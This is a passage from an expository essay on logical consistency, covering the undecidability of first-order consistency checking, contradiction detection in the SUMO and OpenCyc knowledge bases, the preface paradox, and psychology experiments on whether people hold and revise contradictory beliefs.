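*First-order logic* adds "all" and "some", which makes checking consistency *undecidable*. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every set of first-order sentences, whether the set is consistent. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may run forever if the set is consistent. A search that is still running after a month therefore doesn't show whether the set is consistent.

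Despite undecidability, a particular knowledge base can still be proved consistent by describing one possible situation in which all its sentences are true. A care home with a fixed list of residents can also replace "every resident" with the residents' names. If it does the same for everything else its rules mention, the problem becomes propositional again, and an algorithm can always determine whether the rules are consistent, though perhaps slowly.

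In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues tested a 2010 version of SUMO, a hand-built knowledge base of general concepts. People had at first believed its 55,588 formulas to be consistent. The full set was too large to search effectively, so the researchers extracted 48,600 overlapping subsets of related formulas and gave a theorem prover three seconds on each. The prover found contradictions in 653 subsets and showed that 6,566 were consistent. It ran out of time on the other 41,381, or about 85%.

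All 653 contradictions involved the same faulty definition of the union of two classes. The researchers found no more after removing it, and described SUMO as consistent to the best of their knowledge. They also found two contradictions in part of OpenCyc, a public version of Cyc. One came from axioms that confused periods of time with geographical regions.

The computation needed to check consistency also affects default logic, since a default applies only if its justification is consistent with the other beliefs. *Non-monotonicity and Real-time Reasoning* objects that most forms of nonmonotonic reasoning "cannot be carried out even in principle", because they depend on consistency tests or general theorem proving. This objection is strongest for first-order logic.

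### The preface paradox

Even with unlimited computing power, a careful reasoner could have good grounds for beliefs that cannot all be true. The philosopher David Makinson described such a case in 1965. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, he took it from a 1952 mathematics book by Raymond Wilder, who apologised in the preface for the book's errors.

Suppose that a book makes 300 claims. The *preface paradox* has three premises:

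1. The author has checked each claim, and rationally believes it.
2. The author knows that careful authors still make mistakes, and rationally believes that at least one of the 300 claims is false.
3. Anyone who rationally believes each of several claims also rationally believes that they are all true together.

Premises 1 and 3 imply that the author rationally believes all 300 claims are true, but premise 2 implies that the author also rationally believes they are not all true.

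Premises 1 and 2 are both plausible. If each of the book's 300 claims is 99% likely to be true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author can therefore be 99% sure of each claim and about 95% sure that the book contains an error. If errors share a cause, such as one unreliable source, they tend to occur together, which makes an error-free book more likely.

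Many philosophers reject premise 3. Henry Kyburg did so in 1961 because of a similar puzzle about lotteries. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99% likely to lose, but one is certain to win. Kyburg concluded that people may rationally hold beliefs that cannot all be true, so long as they do not combine them into one contradictory belief. On this view, the author is reasonable, but the 300 claims and the admission of error are still inconsistent. A program that stored all 301 and used classical logic could derive any sentence from them.

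In *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, Perlis adapts the paradox to machines. Perlis calls a reasoner *recollective* if it remembers which of its beliefs came from defaults, and *Socratic* if it believes that at least one of the default beliefs it still holds is false. Perlis proves that a reasoner that is both cannot be consistent. In the paper's example, a robot zookeeper has used the default that birds fly to record 1,000 birds as able to fly. It believes that each of these birds flies, and also that at least one of them does not.

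A robot's belief that "some of my beliefs are false" does not by itself create a formal contradiction. To derive one, the robot would also have to know exactly which beliefs it has, and the claim that a list of them was complete would be a further belief.

A common reply is that beliefs come in degrees, so the author can be 99% confident in each claim and 5% confident that they are all true without contradiction. *Logic of the preface paradox* instead keeps the two statements consistent by basing them on different grounds. The author's efforts to remove errors support the claims, and past experience of finding errors in print supports the apology.

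Perlis answers that agents also need plain statements to act on. He defines a *use-belief* as a statement an agent is willing to use as a step in reasoning about what to do. For example, someone who thinks their car is probably where they parked it, but checks the bus times in case it is missing, has only a belief about a probability. If they make no other arrangements, they are using the plain statement "my car is where I left it", even if they would admit that it might not be.

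Suppose the care home's robot has dietary records for 300 residents, each 99% likely to be correct. It makes sense for the robot to rely on each record when preparing breakfast, and also to schedule an audit because at least one record is probably wrong. If the robot stores all these assumptions as plain statements, its knowledge base is inconsistent.

A robot could instead use probabilities throughout, and Perlis does not show that this is impossible. But the robot could not store a separate probability for each of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of correct and incorrect records. If it treated the records as independent, it would need only 300 probabilities, but it would get wrong answers if one clerk had miscopied a whole page.

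### Hewitt's claim about large information systems

The computer scientist Carl Hewitt went further than Perlis, claiming in *Formalizing common sense reasoning for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration* (2008) that large information systems are always full of inconsistencies and that nobody can remove them all. He points to conflicts among a system's code, its documentation and its "use cases", which describe how people can use and test it. Different groups maintain each of these, and when they negotiate a change, they introduce new inconsistencies without knowing where. Developers also leave some known conflicts alone because the risk doesn't justify fixing them.

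Hewitt uses *inconsistency robustness* to mean how well an information system performs when inconsistencies are always present throughout it. A basic principle of *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (Hewitt, 2009) is to make contradictions explicit so that people can set out the arguments for and against a claim. Hewitt does not think that revising beliefs can make a large system consistent. Nor does he expect probabilities to help, because there are usually several ways to calculate one, and some may give a result close to 0% while others give one close to 100%.

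Hewitt illustrates a hidden contradiction with rules based on Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. Sane airmen are obliged to fly, and those obliged to fly do so. Yossarian is sane, so he flies. But anyone who flies is crazy, and crazy people are not obliged to fly. A sane person who is not obliged to fly does not fly. So Yossarian both flies and does not fly, although no two of the starting sentences directly contradict each other. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that the moon flies an aircraft.

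Hewitt's claim about software is less precise than this example. In a 2013 mailing-list discussion, which Dennis (2013) quotes, Timothy Chow asked him what he meant by an "inconsistency" in a large software system. Hewitt counts tens of thousands of known bugs as inconsistencies. A program that crashes has a bug, but the bug is a logical contradiction only if somebody has also stated that the program does not crash.

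Another participant, Steven Ericsson-Zenith, objected that accepting inconsistency would encourage a lack of rigour. Hewitt (2013) replied that classical logic is inadequate for reasoning about such systems. He advised against using theorem provers that use proof by contradiction, since they could produce unreliable conclusions.

The developers of SUMO use such provers safely by inspecting each proof, as Pease and Schulz describe in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*. If the contradiction did not depend on the sentence that the prover added to test the answer, it was already in the knowledge base, so the developers discard the answer and repair the fault.

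By then SUMO had about 80,000 hand-written statements, and its developers typically found only a few contradictions a year. One contradiction, which took a 120-step proof to derive, involved the United Nations. Under one axiom, anything located in an airstream was a gas, but SUMO classifies the United Nations as a collection, which cannot be a gas. The developers changed "located in" to "part of", since a bird can be in an airstream without being a gas. They report that SUMO gave accurate and useful results even while it contained undiscovered contradictions. A possible reason, Perlis suggests, is that everyday reasoning uses short chains of inference and so may rarely reach deeply hidden contradictions.

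Pease and Schulz's tools include an editor that checks for common mistakes, about 50 standing tests, and a program that removes axioms one at a time to find which ones cause a contradiction. Even with these tools, they cannot prove that all of SUMO is consistent. Mathematics provides stronger evidence that consistency can be engineered. Schulz and colleagues also searched the Mizar library, a collection of computer-checked mathematics with about 147,000 formulas in the version they used, and found no contradictions.

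Everyday and scientific knowledge is harder to control than mathematics. In *Inconsistency Monitoring in a Large Scientific Knowledge Base*, Chaudhri, Katragadda and colleagues (2014) consider contradictions inevitable in large scientific knowledge bases, because ways of modelling a subject change and conflicting approaches can coexist. Perlis accepts that designers can guarantee consistency by severely restricting a system's language and methods of inference, but thinks such restrictions are unsuitable for common sense.

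The care home could design its database to accept only one allergy status per resident. The hospital's record on Ana would then block the doctor's. But if the hospital was wrong, the database would be consistent and still contain the error, and the staff would not have the doctor's record, which might have alerted them to it.

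## Do people hold beliefs that contradict each other?

Perlis's examples of everyday contradictions are mostly imagined. Psychologists have to question people to find out whether they hold contradictory beliefs, and the answers are hard to interpret. Someone who gives two incompatible answers may not have held contradictory beliefs at any one moment. They may have guessed one of the answers, understood a word differently the second time, or changed their mind in between.

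In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo (2025) write that they know of no earlier systematic demonstration that people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time. They discuss some studies that come close. In a 2008 study by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, people who were asked a question twice, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, gave different answers. Few people have any belief about that percentage, so the answers were probably guesses. Other researchers have found people who explain disease by both microbes and witchcraft. But these people may use the two explanations for different illnesses, or combine them, for example by supposing that a witch sent the microbes.

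Sommer and Lombrozo propose three criteria for a genuine case:

1. One person gives inconsistent answers, without the time or opportunity to learn anything new between them.
2. The answers plausibly express the person's beliefs, and are not guesses.
3. The person acknowledges the inconsistency, which makes it unlikely that they simply misunderstood a question.

The third criterion excludes anyone who holds contradictory beliefs but will not admit it, so a count that relies on this criterion is likely to be too low.

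### Whales, mammals and hair

For their first experiment, Sommer and Lombrozo wrote four sets of three general-knowledge questions. In one set, they asked whether whales have hair, then whether whales are mammals, then whether every mammal has hair.

One set of questions was "Do whales have hair?", "Are whales mammals?" and "Do all mammals have hair?" Anyone who answers "no", "yes" and "yes" has given inconsistent answers. (Whales are mammals, and they do have a little hair.) Any two of these answers are compatible, but all three together are not. Another set was about the month in which the US presidential vote is certified, the date in 2021 when protesters stormed the Capitol, and the official event taking place there at the time. A person might answer "December", "6 January" and "the certification of the vote", which puts the certification in two different months.

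The final sample was 500 adults in the United States, who each answered one set of questions online. Some saw the questions in the order above, which hides the connection until the end. Others saw them in reverse, so they had considered whether all mammals have hair and whether whales are mammals before they reached the question about whales' hair. Everyone could answer "I don't know", which gave them less reason to guess. The researchers counted anyone who used this option as consistent.

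Across the four sets, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers when the order hid the connection, compared with 8% when the order revealed it. Only 27% and 39%, respectively, gave answers that were both consistent and correct.

Participants then saw their three answers together and could choose to change any of them. In the group where the order had hidden the connection, 23% did, compared with 10.7% in the other group. People whose answers were inconsistent were much more likely to make a change. Of the 83 people who changed something, 69.9% chose to change an answer responsible for an inconsistency. The researchers describe this as revising "toward consistency", but they did not require participants to give a new answer, so they could not check whether the final set was consistent.

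Both groups answered the same questions, so ignorance of whales or politics does not explain the difference between them. But the order of the questions might have affected how people understood them, as well as what they remembered.

### Separating beliefs from interpretations

The second experiment tested that possibility by adding questions that people tend to reinterpret. One set was "Do all ducks lay eggs?", "Do male ducks lay eggs?" and "Are male ducks considered ducks?" The answers "yes", "no" and "yes" contradict each other, but someone who gives them probably took the first question to be about species of duck, and thought about males only when the second question mentioned them. Their beliefs about ducks would then be consistent.

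In this experiment, 274 adults each answered one set like the whale questions and one like the duck questions, always in the order that hid the connection. They then reviewed their answers as before and gave a reason for their decision. Those who made a change could say that their original answer was wrong or that their interpretation of the question had changed. Those who made no change could say that their answers were inconsistent but they were unsure what to do, or that some reading of the questions made all their answers correct.

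| Result | Sets like the whale questions | Sets like the duck questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of these, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, blamed their interpretation of the questions | 56% | 87% |

The gap between 42% and 8% is the best evidence that the whale questions revealed some contradictory beliefs. But more than half of the people with inconsistent answers blamed their interpretation of the questions. Some may have been saving face, but others may have been right, because a person could take "all mammals have hair" as a default and regard whales as an exception.

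Only 8% of the participants, or about 22 people, gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them, and blamed the inconsistency on the answers themselves. Sommer and Lombrozo call this a highly conservative estimate for their sample. The researchers designed the questions to bring out contradictions, so the figure does not estimate how many of a person's beliefs conflict.

Another limitation is that some participants may never have thought about whether whales have hair. Philosophers call a belief *occurrent* if the person is thinking of it now, and *dispositional* if the person tends to affirm it when the subject comes up. Sommer and Lombrozo accept that their questions mainly reveal dispositional beliefs, but reply that the conflicting dispositions were present within so short a time that people had little chance to learn anything. This reply is reasonable, but the result is still weaker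 evidence about stored beliefs, because a person may work out "whales have no hair" on the spot from a mental picture of a whale, whereas a computer's knowledge base contains its sentences before anyone asks a question.

### Fragments, motives and access

Psychologists and philosophers have offered several explanations of how one person could hold contradictory beliefs. According to *fragmentation* theories, people store beliefs in separate compartments and check for consistency only within each one. Such a mind would resemble Cyc, whose microtheories may conflict with one another. Other theorists hold that people apply different standards of consistency to beliefs they are attached to, such as political ones, and so keep contradictions that suit them.

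Sommer and two colleagues argued in 2023 that contradictions need no special explanation, since nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency. In their view, researchers need to explain how people achieve as much consistency as they do. According to their *accessibility* theory, people check and correct only the beliefs that are available in memory at the same time.

A nurse in the care home could make the same kind of mistake as the people who answered the whale questions. She may trust the hospital's record that Ana is allergic to penicillin, and know that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, but still say that Ana can have amoxicillin because the allergy does not come to mind. According to the accessibility theory, she would correct herself as soon as she thought of all the relevant facts together. If she were protecting a belief that mattered to her, she might instead resist the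 correction or look for an excuse.

The experiments show that contradictions can occur without a strong motive, since few people care whether whales are hairy. Most revisions also went in the direction the accessibility theory predicts. But motives could still protect other beliefs, and the experiments did not compare topics people care about with topics they do not.

Fragmentation is harder to rule out. If each fragment covers a topic, beliefs about whales, mammals and hair should be in the same one, and people should have noticed the conflict. Sommer and Lombrozo object that if a fragment can be as small as a single statement, the idea explains very little. They concede that most fragmentation theories are too undeveloped to make specific predictions about their questions. The effect of question order does not settle whether beliefs are fragmented either, because a well-placed question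 might bring two fragments together. A better test would need an independent way to find the boundaries between fragments. Researchers could then see whether contradictions are more common between fragments than within them, even when people can recall the beliefs equally easily.

### Contradictory conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories seem a good place to look for contradictions that people are motivated to keep. In *Dead and Alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) asked 137 British psychology students to rate their agreement with various theories about Princess Diana's death from 1 to 7. Students who gave higher ratings to the theory that she faked her death also tended to give higher ratings to the theory that business enemies of the Fayed family killed her. The correlation was 0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the faked-death theory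 and the theory that rogue British agents killed her was only 0.15, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

In Wood and colleagues' second study, of 102 students, the more participants believed that Osama bin Laden was already dead when US forces raided his compound in 2011, the more they believed that he was still alive. The researchers attributed this to a broader belief that the authorities were hiding something. Both theories fit that belief, even though they contradict each other, and belief in a cover-up statistically accounted for the correlation between them.

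These results do not establish that conspiracy theorists believe contradictions, although other researchers often cited them as evidence of this. Someone who is convinced of a cover-up but does not know what it conceals can consistently think that either theory might be true. The ratings in the second study also combined agreement with judgements of how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering each theory was, and a person can find two incompatible theories worth considering without believing both.

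The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raised a similar objection, summarised in Reason's *This Just In*, that the ratings allowed people to suspect a theory was true without believing it. In an earlier critique, *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems* (2018), Hagen complained that two of the three researchers had since recognised problems with the idea that conspiracy theorists have a single closed belief system, but had not acknowledged the problem with their own study.

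The correlation is also weak evidence, because it can be positive even if nobody believes both theories. Suppose eight out of ten people strongly reject both a murder and a faked death, rating each 1 out of 7. The other two are sure it was murder, so they rate murder 7 and a faked death 2. The correlation is then a perfect 1, although all ten people reject the faked death. The real students' ratings did not fit this pattern exactly, but their average rating for a faked death was only 1.52.

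van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested whether people who reject both theories produce most of the correlation. They first asked 796 people in the United Kingdom whether the official accounts of eight events or topics were true, and then asked them to rate two contradictory conspiracy theories about each. For the whole sample, all eight correlations were positive, as in the earlier research. They were also positive among people who accepted the official accounts.

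If people tend to believe contradictory conspiracy theories, the correlation should also appear among those who reject the official account. In this group, it was positive and statistically significant for only one topic, the claim that somebody is suppressing a cure for cancer, where it was a weak 0.17. For Hitler's death it was −0.64, so people who thought he had escaped to Argentina tended to reject the theory that the Russians killed him. The 224 people who rejected the official account of Diana's death rated the theory that the government killed her 3.68 out of 5 on average, but rated the theory that she faked her death only 1.31.

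A second study, of 5,261 people in the Netherlands, had more mixed results. Among people who rejected the official accounts, the correlation was 0.33 for climate change and 0.11 for both Covid-19 and the 9/11 attacks, but −0.35 for Hitler's death. Some of these theories may not seem contradictory to the people who rate them. In the British study, for example, one theory about 9/11 was that the US government let the attacks happen, and the other was that it carried them out. A suspicious person could treat these as milder and stronger versions of one accusation, but it is harder to reconcile a claim that someone is dead with a claim that the same person is alive.

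In four studies with 7,641 participants and 28 sets of theories, van Prooijen and colleagues found that beliefs in contradictory conspiracy theories were negatively correlated overall among people who rejected the official accounts. This was mainly due to theories about whether someone was dead or alive. The result undermines the claim that people systematically believe contradictory conspiracy theories, but it does not rule out that some people do. Van Prooijen told the Association for Psychological Science that such people exist but are exceptions. To find out how common they are, researchers would have to count the people who accept both theories and check that they mean it, because, as Sommer and Lombrozo point out, some people may endorse a conspiracy theory only to signal their opposition to authority.

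### Culture and contradiction

The psychologists Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett (1999) are the best-known supporters of the view that people from East Asian cultures are more open to contradictions than Westerners are. The philosopher Ripley (2011) objects in *Contradictions at the borders* that they use the word "contradiction" much too broadly. They count people as tolerating contradiction if they prefer compromise to an adversarial way of settling disputes, or prefer the proverb "too humble is half proud" to "one against all is certain to fall".

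They also count attempts to reconcile the claim that most long-lived people eat fish or chicken with the claim that a strict vegetarian diet is healthier. Both claims can be true, because if few people are strict vegetarians, most long-lived people will eat fish or chicken even if vegetarians tend to live longer. Ripley accepts that Peng and Nisbett may have found a real cultural difference, but not that it concerns contradictions in the logician's sense.

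For a 2007 conference paper, Brian Huss and Yang Yingli asked people in Canada and China about several logical puzzles, including a description of weather on the borderline between rain and no rain. The Chinese participants were much more willing to agree that "It's raining and it's not raining".

Ripley suggests that Westerners may follow a cultural norm against agreeing with contradictions, in the way that some English speakers object to ending a sentence with a preposition although they do it themselves. But East Asians might instead have a norm in favour of agreeing with contradictions, or both groups might have a norm that differs in strength. The comparison does not show which of these is true. It also does not show that anyone in either country believed a contradiction, since people may use "It's raining and it's not raining" to describe drizzle.

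### "Tall and not tall"

Words such as "tall", "rich" and "near" are *vague*, meaning that they have clear cases and clear non-cases but no obvious boundary between them. Ripley calls a sentence such as "Jackie is rich and Jackie isn't rich" a *borderline contradiction* when Jackie is neither clearly rich nor clearly not rich.

In his experiment, 149 students in North Carolina saw seven pairs of a circle and a square. The shapes were far apart in the first pair, gradually got closer, and touched in the last. Each student was given one sentence and rated it for every pair, from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). Some rated "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square" or a shorter version, "The circle both is and isn't near the square". Others rated one of two versions of "The circle neither is nor isn't near the square". In classical logic the "neither" sentence is also a contradiction,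 because it denies both that the circle is near the square and that it is not near.

Agreement was low for the clear cases and higher in the middle. The highest average for any pair was 4.1, just above the midpoint of the scale. This understates how strongly individual students agreed, because they chose different pairs as the best borderline case. Students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common was 7. About half the students, 76, gave ratings that rose to a peak and then fell. Only 14 gave the lowest rating to every pair, as a strict opponent of contradictions would.

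Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up. The students marked sentences about each man as true, false or "can't tell". For the man who was 5 feet 11 inches (180 cm) tall, 44.7% marked "tall and not tall" as true, and 40.8% marked it as false. A larger share, 53.9%, accepted that he was "neither tall nor not tall", and over half of these students also accepted that he was "tall and not tall".

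In a later online experiment, 148 people read about someone in the middle range of height, wealth, age or some other quality, and then accepted or rejected similar descriptions. They accepted "neither" sentences significantly more often than "and" sentences. About half accepted an "and" sentence at least once, but very few ever accepted one while rejecting the matching "neither" sentence.

### What people mean by such sentences

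People who agree with these sentences may not be agreeing with contradictions. They might change the meaning of "near" halfway through, so that the circle is near by one standard and not near by another. If "near" worked like "you", its meaning could change only when the word occurred twice. A speaker who turns from one listener to another can say "Mona sees you, and Louie sees you" and mean two different people, but "Mona sees you, and Louie does too" must be about one person. The short sentence "The circle both is and isn't near the square" contains "near" only once, yet Ripley found no significant difference in agreement between the short and long versions. He thinks people could still be judging the two halves of the sentence by different standards, even if "near" keeps its meaning.

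*Fuzzy logic* treats these sentences as real contradictions but allows them to be partly true. It gives each sentence a value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, and the value of "A and B" is the lower of the values of A and B. If "the circle is near" has a value of 0.5, then "the circle is not near" and "the circle is near and not near" also have a value of 0.5. No contradiction can have a higher value than this. If a student's ratings matched these values, they would therefore peak near 4, but most students' ratings peaked at 6 or 7.

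A dialetheist can use the same arithmetic and interpret 0.5 as "both true and false". On this view the students were right to agree, because the circle really is both near and not near. Ripley, who defends such a theory elsewhere, has to explain why they did not agree more strongly, and he appeals to a Western norm against contradictions. He considers dialetheism and the shift of standards the two most plausible explanations of his results, and expects it would be hard to design an experiment to decide between them.

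The police line-up answers provide some further evidence. In ordinary logic, "A and B" is true only if both A and B are true. Of the 34 students who accepted that the 5-foot-11 man was "tall and not tall", only one marked both "tall" and "not tall" as true when each appeared separately. Eleven marked both as false, and most of the rest marked one as true and the other as false. A dialetheist could reply that "false" is a correct answer for a sentence that is both true and false, but would still need to explain why the same people preferred "true" for the combined statement.

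Alxatib and Pelletier explain the pattern by giving "tall" a strict and a loose meaning. Suppose reasonable people draw the line for tallness at 177, 180 or 182 cm. A man of 179 cm is loosely tall because he passes one of these limits, but he is not strictly tall because he does not pass them all. He is not strictly "not tall" either, because he would have to fall below all three. People normally choose the strict meaning because it is more informative, so they reject both "tall" and "not tall" as descriptions of him. But nobody can be both strictly tall and strictly not tall, so people give "tall and not tall" the loose meaning, that he is tall by some standards and not by others.

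This account also fits the preference for "neither". With the strict meaning, "neither tall nor not tall" is immediately true of a man of middling height, whereas "tall and not tall" makes sense only on a second attempt at interpretation. But the account is still disputed. *Acceptable Contradictions* (2013) argues that a closely related theory gives the wrong results for some sentences containing "or", and proposes a variant of fuzzy logic instead. The philosopher Égré models people as perceiving a height with some random error and comparing it with their own criterion for tallness. From this he derives how readily they accept "tall and not tall" compared with its parts.

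People rarely call a borderline statement both true and false when they have other options. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, asked 174 students to imagine a woman somewhere between the clearly rich and the clearly non-rich. Only 15 described "Susan is rich" as "both true and false". Fifty chose "not true, but also not false", 47 chose "false", and 31 chose "partially true and partially false". In a parallel question about the word "heavy", 15 of 176 students chose "both true and false". The students were judging a simple statement, not an explicit contradiction, but their answers suggest that few of them think about borderline cases as a dialetheist does.

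Most agreement with "tall and not tall" is therefore poor evidence that people believe contradictions. Answers to the whale questions are better evidence, because the questions concern a plain matter of fact and some participants admitted that their answers were wrong.

A difference in standards could also explain why Ana's records disagree. If she once had a mild rash after taking penicillin, the hospital might have recorded an allergy while her family doctor decided the rash did not count as one. They would agree about what had happened to her, but the robot's knowledge base would still contain a direct contradiction. The staff could resolve it by replacing "allergic" with a description of the rash.

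## What do people do when they notice a contradiction?

People can respond to a contradiction only if they notice it, which is harder than it seems. In Daniel Defoe's novel, Robinson Crusoe takes off his clothes, swims out to his wrecked ship and fills his pockets with biscuits. Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto point out in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* that nobody notices such a contradiction when enough text separates the two details. Their account of how people check statements for consistency predicts mistakes even when the statements are side by side.

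### Searching for a situation that fits

Johnson-Laird and colleagues propose that people check whether statements are consistent by trying to imagine one situation, called a *mental model*, in which all of them are true. People judge the statements consistent if they find such a situation and inconsistent if they don't. This procedure resembles the logical definition of consistency, but people start with the most obvious situation and may not look much further.

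One of their problems describes a chair:

1. The chair is saleable if and only if it is elegant.
2. The chair is elegant if and only if it is stable.
3. The chair is saleable or it is stable, or both.

A reader imagines a chair with all three qualities, and it fits every statement. Another version replaces the first two statements with "The chair is unsaleable if and only if it is inelegant" and "The chair is inelegant if and only if it is unstable". These are logically equivalent to the originals, but they suggest a chair with none of the three qualities. That chair conflicts with statement 3, so the reader has to discard it and imagine another. Participants answered 97% of problems correctly when the first model fitted the statements, but only 39% when it did not. The researchers balanced negative words across the two kinds of problem, so those words do not explain the difference.

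The account also predicts that people will overlook some contradictions, because a mental model represents what is true in a situation and people soon forget what is false in it. One example pairs the statement "The tray is portable or else not both beautiful and heavy" with the statement that the tray is portable but not beautiful.

The two statements cannot both be true, although a reader who imagines a portable tray sees no conflict. "Or else" means that exactly one part of the first statement is true. If the true part is that the tray is portable, the other part is false, so the tray is both beautiful and heavy. But according to the second statement, it is not beautiful. If the tray is not portable, the second statement is false.

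Participants solved only 27% of problems in which forgetting what is false leads to the wrong answer, compared with 86% of similar problems in which it does no harm. In some of the harder problems, forgetting what is false makes inconsistent statements look consistent, and in others it makes consistent statements look inconsistent. Only 11 of the 459 participants went against the trend. People made the same kinds of mistake when the researchers replaced "or else" with "Only one of the following assertions is true", so misunderstanding that phrase does not explain the results. The results are good evidence about how people check for consistency, but they give little idea of how often people miss contradictions in daily life, where few descriptions are as contorted as the one about the tray.

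### Doubting the rule or the fact

When people notice a contradiction, they have to choose which statement to give up. Elio and Pelletier (1997) studied this choice in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*. They gave students a rule, a fact and the conclusion that follows from them, and then told the students that the conclusion was false. The students could restore consistency by rejecting either the rule or the fact.

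In the first experiment, with 120 students, 25% of those whose problems used meaningless symbols kept the rule and rejected the fact, compared with 14% of those who read science-fiction stories. However, two of the three available answers involved giving up the rule, so random choices would have kept it 33% of the time. A later experiment with 35 students is more convincing because it offered one answer that rejected the rule and one that rejected the fact. In one problem, the rule was that a photography club should admit non-students if it receives student fees and also charges its members dues. One club did both, but its by-laws restricted membership to students. In problems of this type, students chose to reject the rule 82% of the time.

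Rejecting a rule need not mean throwing it away. Elio (1998), in *How to Disbelieve p->q*, asked 42 students which statement they doubted and how they would change it. One of the rules was "If the ignition key is turned, then the car starts", and the contradiction was a car that did not start. Students' willingness to doubt a rule depended on what kind of rule it was:

| Kind of rule | Example | Students' choices to doubt the rule |
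|---|---|---|
| Promise | If Susan completes the report by the weekend, her boss will give her a day off | 84% |
| Cause and effect, with many possible obstacles | If John studies hard, he does well on the test | 74% |
| Cause and effect, with few possible obstacles | If Mary jumps in the pool, she gets wet | 57% |
| Unfamiliar definition | If a plant is an equisetium, it spreads by creeping root stems | 45% |
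| Familiar definition | If a mineral is a diamond, it is made of compressed carbon | 39% |

When students doubted a rule that could fail for many reasons, such as the one about the car, about two thirds of their changes added a condition, for example that the battery is not dead. In another 27%, they turned the rule into a default, for example by writing that the car "should" start. They simply called the rule incorrect in only 1%.

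The preference for doubting the rule is weaker when people can also express uncertainty. In *What to Believe When Inferences are Contradicted* (Elio, 1997), participants could reject the rule, reject the fact or be uncertain about both. For causal rules with many obstacles, 33% rejected the rule and 43% rejected the fact. For those with few obstacles, the figures were 26% and 54%. Participants again rejected promises most often, with 52% doing so. People seem to doubt a rule when they can easily imagine an exception to it. If Mary is dry, it is easier to suppose that she never jumped into the pool than that she jumped in and stayed dry.

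In the care home, Ben is diabetic and rule 5 is to serve him no sugar. If staff saw a doctor giving him sugar, few would conclude that he was not diabetic. They would probably add "unless his blood sugar is dangerously low" to the rule. The two records on Ana, however, contradict each other directly, and there is no rule to amend.

### Changing what a statement means

People can also deal with a direct contradiction by reinterpreting it. Anderson and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which the psychologists Dean Sharpe and Guy Lacroix told a story to 24 adults and 48 children aged three to eight. One character asks another, "Did you like your supper?" The other answers, "Yes and no. I liked my supper and I didn't like it." Sharpe and Lacroix then asked what the second character meant.

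About 70% of the participants, including some four-year-olds, thought the character liked one part of the supper and disliked another. Two adults and nine children instead reinterpreted "like", for example by suggesting that the supper was average. Four adults and one child thought the character disliked the supper and was being polite. Each of these interpretations makes the character's opinion consistent.

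The participants were interpreting someone else's words, and "yes and no" is a familiar way to give a mixed answer. They might have been less willing to reconcile the accounts of two witnesses who flatly disagreed. Still, the experiment shows that even young children can find a consistent meaning for a sentence that contradicts itself if taken literally.

The psychologist Ruth Byrne (1989) found that people also reinterpret rules before any contradiction appears. Anderson and colleagues give her example:

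1. She will study late in the library if she has an essay to write.
2. She has an essay to write.

Ninety-six percent of participants accepted the conclusion that she will study late in the library. Byrne then added a third statement, "If the library stays open, then she will study late in the library", and acceptance fell to 38%. The conclusion still follows in classical logic, because classical logic is monotonic.

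The extra statement reminds people that a student cannot study in a closed library. They then seem to read the first rule as "If she has an essay to write and the library is open, she will study late there", and nobody has told them that the library is open. Elio describes related work in which the effect depends on the content of the added rule. People read that Mary will go to a play if she meets her friend, and that she has met her friend. They become reluctant to conclude that she will go when they also read "If she has enough money, she will go to a play", but not when the added rule is "If she meets her family, she will go to a play", which merely gives another reason for going.

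Participants who reject the conclusion may therefore be reasoning correctly from a rule they understood differently. In Elio's view, they are treating it as a default. A program using default logic could do the same, but its programmer would have to write the condition about opening hours into the rule, whereas Byrne's participants supplied it from what they knew about libraries.

### Minimal change or a good explanation

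Many philosophers and computer scientists hold that a rational person who finds a contradiction should give up no more beliefs than consistency requires. This principle of *minimal change* underlies the formal theories of belief revision. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors illustrated it with a bank robbery. Suppose you believe that everyone in the bank after four o'clock was an employee, and that all employees are honest. Then you learn that somebody in the bank stole money after four. You have to give up one of your two beliefs, but giving up both would waste information.

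Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi, in *Reasoning from inconsistency to consistency*, argue that people use their knowledge of causes to explain how a contradiction arose. For example, if a viper's bite is fatal but someone survived one, the smallest changes that resolve the contradiction are to accept that the bite is not always deadly or that the viper did not bite this person. According to Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2015), in *Domino effects in causal contradictions*, people more often suggest that the victim received an antidote or was wearing heavy clothing. They also prefer these two explanations when shown all four.

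Other experiments support the view that explanation guides revision. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2013), in *Cognitive changes from explanations*, found that people revise inconsistent statements faster when they already have an explanation in mind. Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) found that people asked to rate explanations of inconsistencies considered a cause together with its effect more probable than the cause alone. This is a mistake, because two events can't be more likely to occur together than either is to occur at all. People's preference for a complete story can therefore lead them to overestimate its probability.

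In the 2015 experiments, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird tested whether people also discard more beliefs than they need to. Participants read three statements, such as "David put a book on the shelf", "The shelf collapsed" and "The vase broke". They then learned that one of the events had not happened and answered a question about another. If David did not put a book on the shelf, the shelf could still have collapsed for some other reason, so someone who strictly followed minimal change would still believe that it collapsed.

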